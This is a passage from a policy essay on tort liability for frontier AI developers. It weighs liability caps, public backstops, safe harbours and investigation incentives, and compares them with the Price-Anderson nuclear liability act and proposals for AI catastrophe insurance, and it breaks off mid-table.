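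A public backstop would address correlated losses more directly. A government can borrow to compensate victims after a disaster and recover the money over many years through taxes or fees on developers. But a government has no special knowledge of the risk. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an attack range from 0.1% to 1%, a fair annual fee for covering the full $100 billion could be anywhere from $100 million to $1 billion. If the fee does not fall when developers take precautions, the backstop creates moral hazard, as a cap does.

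Legislators may find a cap easier to pass because it does not add a large potential debt to the government's accounts. It seems cheaper only because its cost falls on victims after an accident and does not appear in the budget.

### Court error and legal uncertainty

Judges and juries may wrongly blame a careful developer. After a disaster, hindsight may also make the danger seem more obvious to them than it was. Ball worries that people with no expertise in AI will write the first real safety standards for frontier models, and that those standards will depend on which cases reach court first. Most lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents. When cases go to trial, juries sometimes award very different amounts for similar injuries.

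Ball also argues that almost any misuse of a human-level intelligence is foreseeable, so foreseeability does little to limit a developer's liability. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water from a spring that gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything drinkers later did with that intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that courts may also discourage innovation by judging negligence, defective products and medical malpractice against customary practice. This acts as a tax on innovators and a subsidy for firms that copy conventional technology. Suppose the usual method of monitoring an AI model misses ten attacks in 1,000, and a new method misses five. A developer that uses the new method may have to explain in court why it departed from normal practice, even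 though its model is safer.

This problem may be smaller than it sounds. Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) cites Judge Learned Hand's statement in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that custom is "never" the measure of negligence. A court that follows Hand can find a whole industry careless for ignoring a better method, or accept a new method that nobody else uses. Liability can also encourage innovation. The Cato Institute describes a common counterargument that doctors may adopt new technology to protect themselves from lawsuits.

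Whether court errors keep a system off the market depends on how often they happen and how profitable the system is. In the $100 billion example, the developer earns $400 million a year after paying for the precaution, and the remaining expected harm is $500 million a year. If courts wrongly blamed the careful developer for a fifth of that harm, it would expect to pay $100 million a year in damages and would still release the system. Ignoring legal fees, it would withhold the system only if courts blamed it for more than 80% of the harm. If the system's revenue were $400 million instead of $700 million, that threshold would fall to 20%.

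Court errors can also make developers less careful. Suppose courts decide at random, so that a developer loses half its cases whether or not it was careful. With the precaution, it would expect to pay $300 million for the precaution and $250 million in damages. Without it, the developer would expect to pay only the damages, which would be $500 million, so being careless would save it $50 million a year. Better courts would improve both safety and the supply of useful systems, whereas a cap reduces correct awards along with mistaken ones.

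A conditional safe harbour is more useful here, because developers can know in advance what they have to do. Ball proposes that private bodies licensed by the government set safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He compares this to the protection that telephone and electricity companies have when customers use their services to commit crimes.

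Ball acknowledges that those industries are often heavily regulated, so the comparison supports replacing liability with strong regulation, but not removing liability without replacing it. An electricity company cannot tell whether a customer is using its power to commit fraud, whereas an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can often monitor requests and refuse some of them. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse, though he leaves open how far their liability should extend.

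A safe harbour can also bring back the problem that Parchomovsky and Stein identify, because developers who qualify by following a fixed list of measures have little reason to invent better ones. Weil and Arnold warn that a safe harbour based only on transparency and outside evaluation would greatly reduce developers' incentives to take precautions the law does not require. Ball hopes that competition between several private bodies would keep standards from becoming outdated.

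Clearer standards could reduce uncertainty without granting immunity. A legislature could list the tests and safeguards it expects, and courts could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Judges can also dismiss weak claims early, as Ramakrishnan suggests, by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care or that no reasonable jury could find it negligent. Parchomovsky and Stein propose changing tort law to make it more favourable to innovation. Strict liability could also reduce uncertainty, because courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. Weil argues that it would also spare developers from complying with a different safety standard in each state. Courts could still make mistakes about causation and damages.

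Congress may take years to agree on national standards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the difficulties of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering only developers of the largest models. The original version, introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a revision that would let states keep more protective laws, but did not release the full text.

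The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate, which relies on the group's own assumptions, covers state AI laws as a whole, so it does not show the value of a liability shield.

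Weil and Arnold accept that there may be a case for limiting liability where mistaken claims are likely to be common. They give healthcare as an example, because many patients suffer injuries even when doctors take proper care. They worry less about mistaken claims over extreme risks, because the events that would lead to lawsuits are rare and easy to identify. The risk of court error is therefore a better argument for protecting medical chatbots from some routine claims than for capping liability after a $100 billion attack.

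### Competition with foreign developers

The United States may gain military and economic advantages if its developers stay ahead of China's, but the developers cannot charge the whole country for those advantages. A developer deciding whether to release a model will therefore ignore part of the model's value. Ball argues that in AI "every month matters" and that one bad court ruling could delay American developers for much longer than a month.

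This justifies a shield only if liability slows American developers more than their rivals. People injured in the United States can sue foreign companies that sell there as well as American ones, though they may find it hard to collect money from a company whose assets are in China. American tort law also generally spares innovating firms from liability for dangers that nobody could have known about.

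Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and Anthropic, an American one. He thinks that if Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it deserved little of the blame. This could put American developers at a disadvantage. A rule that made each company pay only for its own share of the fault would reduce that disadvantage while still leaving American developers liable for their share.

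A general shield would also cover many products with no strategic value. It would protect the developer of a companion chatbot as much as the developer of a model that finds flaws in military software. If other countries responded with shields of their own, American developers would lose any relative advantage, and victims in every country would be worse off.

A shield could even help foreign rivals. Ramakrishnan warns that hostile governments may try to steal American models, and that authoritarian states could use them to improve their military and intelligence services. A developer that owes less when a stolen model causes harm has less reason to invest in security. One theft could reduce the United States' lead more than a lawsuit would.

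The government could instead pay for the strategic benefits it wants by buying models or funding research. In the $100 billion example, a contract that added $150 million a year to the developer's profit would have the same effect as the subsidy. The contract could also require strong protection against theft. Ordinary users would keep their right to sue, and the developer would still pay for any harm its system caused.

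Ball's account of American export controls gives some reason to doubt that Congress would provide the money. The Commerce Department agency that enforces controls on advanced AI chips lacks funding and relies on outdated computer systems, even though the controls have often had bipartisan support. A shield would need no such funding, but it would require legislation, which states would have to pass one by one if Congress did not act.

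### Reasons not to investigate dangers

A developer that studies the dangers of its models may create evidence for people who later sue it. Ramakrishnan considers this particularly worrying for AI because the companies hold much of the expertise, information and technology needed to understand the risks.

Suppose one dangerous ability of a model creates $400 million a year in expected harm, but victims can prove causation for only a quarter of it, so the developer expects to pay $100 million in damages. A $20 million study would find a free repair that halves the harm to $200 million. It would also let victims prove causation for three-quarters of the remaining harm, raising the developer's expected damages to $150 million. The study would leave society $180 million better off, but the developer would be $70 million worse off after paying for it and would therefore rather not run it.

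| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Does it pay to investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $100 million | $170 million | no |
| Full immunity | nothing | $20 million | no |
| Immunity only for developers that do the study | $100 million | $20 million | yes |
| Legal privilege for the study | $100 million | $70 million | yes |
| Double damages for developers that do not investigate | $200 million | $170 million | yes |

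With full immunity, the developer no longer has to fear the study's results, but also has no financial reason to look for a repair. A safe harbour can require the study, but the immune developer still has no financial reason to make a repair that costs anything unless the safe harbour requires the repair too.

With a legal privilege, victims could still sue but could not use the study in court. They could prove only a quarter of the remaining $200 million in harm, so the developer would expect to pay $50 million in damages plus the cost of the study. Victims would also be better off than before, because their unpaid losses would fall from $300 million to $150 million. But a developer might label embarrassing documents as safety studies to hide them. The law could limit this by protecting only reports the developer had given to a regulator, and by letting victims prove the same facts with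 other evidence.

Ramakrishnan suggests increasing liability instead. A legislature could authorize extra damages against a developer that did not look for the harm it caused, did not disclose it, or did not hire independent evaluators. It could also make executives and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not used outside investigators. In the example, doubling the damages owed by developers that do not investigate makes skipping the study more expensive than doing it.

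He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, however, since some developers would still prefer not to know. Developers avoid bad news partly because of lawsuits, but also because it can harm their reputation and attract public scrutiny, and neither a privilege nor immunity would change that. Makers of other dangerous products often have to test them or report problems to regulators, which weakens the incentive to remain ignorant. Ramakrishnan proposes rules for frontier AI under which government officials or independent experts would check that developers investigate properly.

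Strict liability would not solve the problem either. Victims could still use evidence of carelessness to seek punitive damages, and a study linking the model to their injuries would still help them prove causation. Under negligence, a thorough study can at least help the developer show that it took reasonable care.

The opposite argument is that lawsuits bring information to light. Hemel examines how the tort system produces knowledge about preventing accidents. Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged his suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If immunity had barred the lawsuit, the family could not have challenged that claim in court.

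The main argument for offering developers a voluntary exchange now is that legislators might move too slowly to require investigations before a serious accident happens. But regulation is politically possible. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York have already passed laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. These laws do not give developers immunity in return.

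### Unpaid harm to third parties

Reducing liability worsens a different market failure, uncompensated harm to third parties. Weil and Arnold expect better information about models to help developers and their customers divide the risk by contract, but that information would not help a hospital that has no contract with the developer.

For this reason, Weil and Arnold do not think transparency can replace liability. They compare AI to climate change, where decades of reasonably clear scientific evidence did not persuade fossil fuel companies to stop causing harm. Many economists favour a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do, and Weil and Arnold think liability can play a similar role in AI. A government cannot easily measure a model's risk in advance and tax it, but courts can often identify which system caused an injury.

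A shield also raises a question of fairness. In the English case *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a judge said that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, its owner should not be allowed to use it at the expense of the injured. Ramakrishnan replies that this rule would drive some valuable products off the market. In the $100 billion example, the system would leave society $2 billion a year better off under the $20 billion cap. But much of that gain would go to people who were never attacked, and the law would not require them to share it with the hospitals that were attacked.

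The benefits a developer does not capture and the harm it does not pay for can partly cancel out when it decides whether to release a system. With no liability, the developer in the example would ignore $2.3 billion in benefits to other people and $1 billion in expected harm. It would release the system, which is the right choice because the benefits are larger. But the two do not cancel out when the developer decides whether to take the precaution. The benefits are the same either way, so only the $500 million in avoidable harm matters, and a developer that does not pay for harm will ignore it. A subsidy can correct the release decision without weakening the incentive to make the system safer.

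## How the Price-Anderson Act works and what it cost

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the new nuclear power industry's liability, required it to carry insurance and provided a government indemnity. Several proposals for AI borrow from it. The cap is still in force, but if one reactor has an accident, the owners of other reactors would now cover most of what the government originally promised to pay.

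### What the industry told Congress

The federal government at first expected to run nuclear power itself, and Congress did not open it to private companies until 1954. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978), which upheld the Price-Anderson Act, these companies soon found that profits were uncertain and the risks substantial. The Court called the danger of vast liability after an accident "the major obstacle" they faced.

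Executives had said much the same at congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957. A trial judge quoted them at length in an earlier stage of the same case, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). Francis McCune of General Electric said he would have to recommend halting work on the company's Dresden power station if Congress did not pass suitable legislation that session. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said his company could not go ahead with a test reactor in Pennsylvania without financial protection. The president of a Cleveland utility called the lack of adequate cover a "formidable roadblock".

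Insurers were willing to cover only part of the risk. The 1957 Act relied on them for the first $60 million per accident and on the government for the next $500 million. A judge found that people living near a reactor could not buy insurance against radiation damage, whatever the odds of an accident.

The executives wanted a law passed and risked little by saying they would stop building without one. McCune's warning is harder to dismiss, because General Electric had already started work on Dresden. But the utilities asked for "insurance or indemnity", which would have protected them even if victims had kept the right to full compensation. Their testimony is good evidence that companies did not want to bear the risk themselves, but weaker evidence that Congress had to limit what victims could recover.

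### Who pays after an accident

Suppose an accident at a large reactor causes $20 billion of harm to people and property outside the plant. The table uses current amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | one policy | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
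| Surcharge of 5% | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Left for Congress to consider | $20 billion − $16.3 billion | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

The first $500 million comes from American Nuclear Insurers, the only insurance pool that sells this cover. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

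Most of the remaining money comes from retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident at one of their reactors. Owners owe the same amount, up to $158 million, for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts. The pool has 95 reactors, including a closed one at San Onofre in California. If a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers, each owner can owe a further 5%.

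Victims might have to wait for this money. The law limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion from the whole industry, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. Once payments reach 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the rest, which helps reserve money for people whose cancers appear decades later.

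The $16.3 billion ceiling applies to the industry as a whole. The failed reactor's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and its owner would pay at most $165.9 million in retrospective premiums, about 1% of the total. In the accident model described earlier, this owner's cap is therefore closer to $166 million than to $16.3 billion, so liability gives it little reason to pay for precautions. But the owner would also lose a valuable power station and have to clean up the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for that work.

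The industry owes nothing above the ceiling. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to protect the public, but does not specify an amount or a source of funds. This commitment is weaker than a public backstop because victims cannot sue to enforce it. When the Supreme Court heard *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), a justice asked whether one Congress could bind the next, and Duke's own lawyer replied that it could not, according to the transcript of the argument.

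### Exclusive liability and the waiver of defences

A nuclear plant contains parts from hundreds of companies. If a faulty pump caused an accident, victims would ordinarily have to work out whether to sue the pump's maker, the engineers or the operator. Under exclusive liability, the operator takes on the liability of all these companies. The Price-Anderson Act does this through insurance rather than by making suppliers immune. The fund pays victims whichever company was legally at fault, so suppliers do not have to pay them.

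Since 1966 the Act has also required operators to give up most of their defences after a severe release of radiation, which the law calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Liability is then close to strict, because an operator cannot escape it by showing that it took reasonable care, or by arguing that a victim was careless or had accepted the risk. Victims also get more time to sue.

How much victims gained from this is disputed. The trial judge, James McMillan, thought that operators had given up "nothing of consequence", because North Carolina courts already applied strict liability to blasting and quarrying and would probably apply it to reactors. The Supreme Court replied that a guaranteed fund and a statutory waiver spared victims the delay and uncertainty of testing that prediction in court. The waiver does not apply to smaller accidents that do not qualify as extraordinary nuclear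 occurrences.

### From government indemnity to an industry pool

Under the original Act, operators faced no liability beyond their insurance, because the government covered the next $500 million and the law barred claims above that. In 1975 Congress introduced retrospective premiums, which gradually replaced the government indemnity.

| Date | Private insurance | Other reactor owners | Federal government | Ceiling |
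|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | nothing | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | nothing | $16.3 billion |

The government's share of the maximum payment fell from 89% to 19% by 1978, when operators could owe $5 million for each of 63 reactors. As more reactors opened, operators' contributions replaced the rest of the government's indemnity and then raised the maximum. By the time of *Senate Report 109-99*, the pool had 103 reactors and the maximum was about $10.7 billion. The number of reactors has since fallen, but operators could now owe more for each one because Congress requires an adjustment for inflation every five years.

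The $500 million of cover that private insurers now provide is worth less than the $60 million they provided in 1957. American consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since then, so the original cover would be worth more than $650 million today. Nearly all the real growth in compensation has come from making reactor owners responsible for one another's accidents.

The government still indemnifies operators of reactors below 100 megawatts, for whom the ceiling remains $560 million. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors could need only one insurance policy, of at most $74 million. The government would pay the other $486 million, or 87% of the total, almost the same share as in 1957. Plants that combine reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts belong to the pool, but the law counts each plant as a single reactor if its total capacity does not exceed 1,300 megawatts.

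The Department of Energy also fully indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Because these contractors do not pay for the harm themselves, the law lets the department fine them for breaking safety rules and allows criminal charges against employees who break those rules knowingly and wilfully.

### Would Duke Power have built its plants anyway?

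In 1973 an environmental group, a trade union and 40 people who lived near two nuclear plants under construction in the Carolinas challenged the Act. They argued that the $560 million cap violated their constitutional rights because an accident could do far more damage. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (2011) cites a forecast of $1.7 billion in damage from a major accident at a 500-megawatt plant. The four reactors Duke Power was building were each more than twice that size.

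American courts hear a challenge to a law only if the law has harmed the challengers and a ruling could help them. No accident had happened, so the residents pointed to the heat and small amounts of radiation that the plants would release. They then had to show that Duke would not have built the plants without the Act. Opponents of nuclear power therefore had to argue that the cap was indispensable, while the utility had a legal reason to deny it.

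By the mid-1970s, utilities were less adamant that they needed the Act than they had been in the 1950s. An industry paper from the 1975 renewal hearings said that some would keep ordering reactors without it if they could raise the money. W. S. Lee, Duke's vice president, testified in 1976 that the company "would attempt to" continue and that he would recommend doing so. He was less sure that suppliers and investors would take part.

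Suppliers gave stronger warnings. Ingersoll-Rand, which made key components, said it would have to leave the nuclear business without a limit on its liability. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made very small parts and believed it was the only supplier of them, said it would probably stop bidding for the work. Other companies had already changed their contracts. One of Duke's major suppliers wanted the right to cancel if the Act expired, with Duke paying its costs and a reasonable profit. A public utility in Sacramento reported similar demands.

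These contract terms are better evidence than testimony, because a supplier that insists on them risks losing an order. But they mainly support the case for exclusive liability. A company that sells a few thousand dollars' worth of bolts will not risk a billion-dollar lawsuit, so it needs someone else to take on that risk, but it doesn't need a limit on victims' total compensation.

McMillan found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and operate the plants without the Act, and then declared the cap unconstitutional. He thought $560 million had no rational relation to the possible losses and that a low limit encouraged operators to be irresponsible about safety.

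The Supreme Court reversed his decision in June 1978 but accepted his finding that the plants depended on the Act. Duke's lawyer had argued that the main obstacle to nuclear power in 1957 was economics rather than liability. Other opponents of the finding argued that the government would have built reactors itself if private companies had refused. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, dismissed that argument because private companies were building the plants that affected the residents.

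Burger then held that the cap was a rational way to encourage private investment. He acknowledged that any figure would be arbitrary, but accepted this one because an accident above the limit was very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened. He also rejected the claim that the cap encouraged carelessness, because operators still had to satisfy strict licensing rules and an accident could bankrupt them even if they did not have to compensate the public in full.

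Three justices agreed with the outcome but thought the lower court should not have decided the constitutional question. One of them, William Rehnquist, suggested that the majority had overlooked limits on the court's jurisdiction in order to remove doubts about an important law.

The finding is limited as economic evidence because it relied heavily on testimony from companies that benefited from the Act, and because the courts did not compare the cap with a higher limit or an unlimited government indemnity. McMillan said that the plants could depend on the Act even if another form of insurance might have served the same purpose.

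The industry's later history supports Duke's point about economics. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors built between 1966 and 1986 had cost, on average, about three times their initial estimates. It also noted that no company proposed a new plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although the liability cap was still in force. The cap may have been necessary for some investment, but it was not enough to keep the industry growing.

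### Payments after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave, the insurers were ready to help. They advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, which brought back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

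The insurers later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, roughly half of the $140 million available from the first layer.

This remains the largest use of the Act's insurance for a commercial reactor. It shows that private insurers can pay routine evacuation costs quickly when the fund is far larger than the claims. No American accident has required retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how reliably reactor owners would pay for another company's disaster, or what Congress would do if the money ran out.

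### What the cap is worth

Economists usually measure the subsidy as the expected harm above the ceiling. If p is the yearly chance of an accident that does H dollars of harm, and C is the ceiling, the subsidy per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) is

p × (H − C)

whenever H is larger than C. A full estimate adds up this amount for every possible size of accident.

Published estimates of the Act's cost differ widely. Later writers usually attribute an estimate of about $22 million per reactor-year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988 to Dubin and Rothwell (1990), and a corrected figure of about $2.3 million to Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998). The figure usually attributed to the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 study is about $600,000. The estimates use different years' prices, but inflation explains only a small part of the gap.

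By the usual account, the two academic papers inferred the risk from the premiums that insurers charge for the first layer, but a premium for moderate losses is weak evidence about extreme ones. An owner now pays $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If that premium paid only for accidents that used the whole policy, it would imply about one such accident every 450 years at each site. With dozens of sites, the country would have had several by now, and it has had none. Much of the premium must therefore pay for smaller claims, legal costs, capital and profit. An economist has to decide how much to subtract for these, and then how quickly the chance of an accident falls as its size increases.

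The alternative is to start from an engineering study. McMillan's judgment reproduces figures from the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which put the yearly chance of at least $900 million in property damage at one in a million per reactor. The chance fell to one in 10 million for $3 billion, one in 100 million for $8 billion and one in a billion for $14 billion. Between $900 million and $14 billion, these figures imply expected damage of less than $2,700 per reactor-year:

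($2.1 billion ÷ 1 million) + ($5 billion ÷ 10 million) + ($6 billion ÷ 100 million) = $2,660

The Environmental Protection Agency thought the study had understated the risk by a factor of between one and several hundred. Multiplying by 300 gives about $800,000. Neither figure includes deaths or illness, and both are in 1970s dollars.

The same uncertainty affects estimates made with today's $16.3 billion ceiling. The accident sizes and probabilities in this table are hypothetical.

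| Harm from one accident | Harm above the ceiling | Subsidy at 1 in 1 million a year | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $13.7 billion | $14,000 | $137,000 | $1.4 million |
| $90 billion | $73.7 billion | $74,000 | $737,000 | $7.4 million |
| $300 billion | $283.7 billion | $284,000 | $2.8 million | $28 million |

The estimates credited to the three studies all fall within this range. Accidents this large are too rare for the industry's safety record to show which column is right.

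The middle estimate, $2.3 million, is small compared with a reactor's revenue. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, uses it to argue that the subsidy has little effect on the price of nuclear power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells electricity at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour earns about $670 million a year, so the subsidy would be about 0.3% of its sales. At $22 million, it would be about 3%.

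The Congressional Budget Office's main cost comparison did not include a separate charge for what utilities would pay without the Act. The omission matters little if the subsidy is $600,000 a year. By contrast, the average cost overrun on reactors built between 1966 and 1986 would be about $2 billion for a 1,000-megawatt plant, in 2006 prices.

A small subsidy makes the early testimony harder to interpret, because companies could have paid for protection worth so little and the industry would hardly have depended on Congress to provide it free. The companies may have exaggerated, or the expected loss may not have been their main concern. A company may refuse to accept a tiny chance of bankruptcy even when the expected loss is small, particularly if no insurer will cover the risk at any price. In that case, the main problem was the lack of insurance, and the government could have sold the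 cover for a fee.

The formula also does not measure how much the Act costs victims. Suppose an operator has $10 billion in assets and causes $90 billion of harm. Without the Act, victims could collect at most $10 billion from the operator, plus its insurance and anything they won from suppliers. Under the Act, they can collect $16.3 billion, mostly from other reactor owners. The formula counts the remaining $73.7 billion as a subsidy, although most of it would probably have gone unpaid without the Act too.

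The Act reduces the most an operator can lose to outsiders' claims from $10 billion to about $166 million. Critics can therefore be right that it protects operators from the consequences of an accident, even though victims may also receive more money under the Act.

### Renewal until 2065

Congress first passed the Act for ten years and has extended it five times. The latest extension, in 2024, moved the expiry date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. Congress did this by changing one number in the law, according to *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Congress also quadrupled the coverage of government contractors for accidents abroad, to $2 billion.

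Critics see these renewals as evidence that a temporary measure has become a permanent subsidy. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, calls the Act a "major legacy subsidy". The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power as Taxpayer Patronage* argues that it makes society bear one of the industry's most intractable risks. In 1957 Congress could say that insurers had almost no experience of reactors, but that explanation is less convincing after nearly 70 years.

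Critics also doubt that insurers are offering as much liability coverage as they can. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that operators can buy far more insurance for their own plants and lost business than the industry says is available for harm to the public. Federal rules require operators to carry more than twice as much insurance for cleaning up the site as for claims from outside it. These comparisons give the critics some support, but an insurer can put an upper limit on damage to a plant more easily than on the harm from a radioactive cloud over a city.

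The nuclear industry argues that it still needs the Act to build new reactors. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, warned in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* that uncertainty over liability could stall new types of reactor. The expiry date matters mainly for new projects, because existing reactors keep their coverage for as long as they operate. Letting the Act lapse in 2025 would have tested the industry's claim without removing protection from any operating plant.

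Defenders also say that the public has gained a reliable source of compensation. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, says the Act benefits the public at minimal cost to taxpayers. The record so far is consistent with that view, but it would look the same if the fund were much too small for a rare disaster. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the limit would apply separately to each reactor. Congress would then have to decide how to handle the remaining $42 billion or more.

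## Whether the nuclear model fits AI

Several proposals would adapt the Price-Anderson Act to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) cites a Financial Times report in which Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said AI firms should be forced to buy nuclear-style insurance. The Act combines that insurance with a liability cap, an industry pool and exclusive liability, and an argument for one of these parts does not necessarily support the others.

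### Trout's package for catastrophic losses

Trout proposes compulsory insurance as one part of a larger scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable to third parties for such an event. Like a reactor operator after a severe accident, it would lose most of its defences, though it could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit the losses. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, even if a customer had used the model carelessly. Trout chooses the developer because he thinks it can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users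 can, especially as models become more autonomous. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what it owed.

This package burdens developers much more than a cap alone would. In the earlier example, a developer's models create a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack, and a $300 million precaution halves that chance. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing for the remaining $500 million of expected harm a year. Under Trout's rules, the developer would owe the full amount and pay it in advance through insurance premiums. A legislature that copied only the cap would limit developers' liability without imposing the duties that come with it in Trout's scheme.

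Trout wants a cap partly because insurers will not accept unlimited losses. He also thinks premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, and that AI's potential benefits to other people justify keeping them affordable. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only lead them to scale back their work.

He offers $200 billion as an example, without an estimate to support it, and cases where that cap is too low are easy to construct. Suppose a model had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but under a $200 billion cap it would save the developer only $100 million. If a model's benefits do not justify its full risk, doing less can also be the right response to a higher cap.

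Private insurers could not cover $200 billion anyway. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at no more than $20 billion. At least $180 billion would have to come from the developer itself, its rivals or the government.

In the later article, Trout also changes his account of why developers would take too little care. In 2024 he treated their inability to pay as the main reason. He now thinks competition and overconfidence matter at least as much, because protection against a rare disaster costs money today and wins few customers. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

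If that guess is right, insurance would help mainly by giving someone outside the company the power to inspect it and a reason to pay for safety research. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would insure a few large developers against catastrophic losses only, and they could not satisfy the law by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up.

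### Government-backed insurance

If private insurers stop at $20 billion, the government is the obvious source of further cover. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a programme similar to the Price-Anderson Act because AI's harms are so hard to price. Its examples include health-care tools and self-driving cars. These are weak candidates for a nuclear-style scheme because a misdiagnosis or a crash usually injures only a few people, and insurers already spread losses of that size.

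The nuclear model suits rare disasters better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering them in layers. Traditional insurers would provide some of the money, but a mutual owned by the frontier developers would probably have to provide more. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their investment if a disaster happens, could add a little. The government would pay for losses above these layers, and in return it could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous models.

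Under the Act, Congress now promises only to consider what to do at the top layer of the nuclear scheme for large reactors, although Trout and colleagues describe that layer as government cover. A real public backstop for AI would therefore commit taxpayers to more than current nuclear law does.

The price of a backstop determines how much moral hazard it creates. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid for federal indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee. His proposed fee on large AI training runs would instead depend on experts' estimates of the risk.

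To encourage honest estimates, Trout would use a payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If experts expect 10% of their colleagues to put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1%, and 30% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. The rule rewards honesty only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

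He also recommends an expiry date so that the programme does not outlast its usefulness. The nuclear precedent is discouraging here, since Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act five times.

### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should jointly cover the rest. He takes the idea from American insurance, where state guaranty funds make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

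Suppose there are five developers, A to E. A causes a $100 billion loss and a court finds it liable, but it has only $20 billion. The table compares Friedman's rule with several others, on the assumption that compulsory insurance adds $20 billion to A's own money and that the other four developers can pay whatever they owe.

| Rule | A pays | Insurers pay | B, C, D and E pay | Victims go without |
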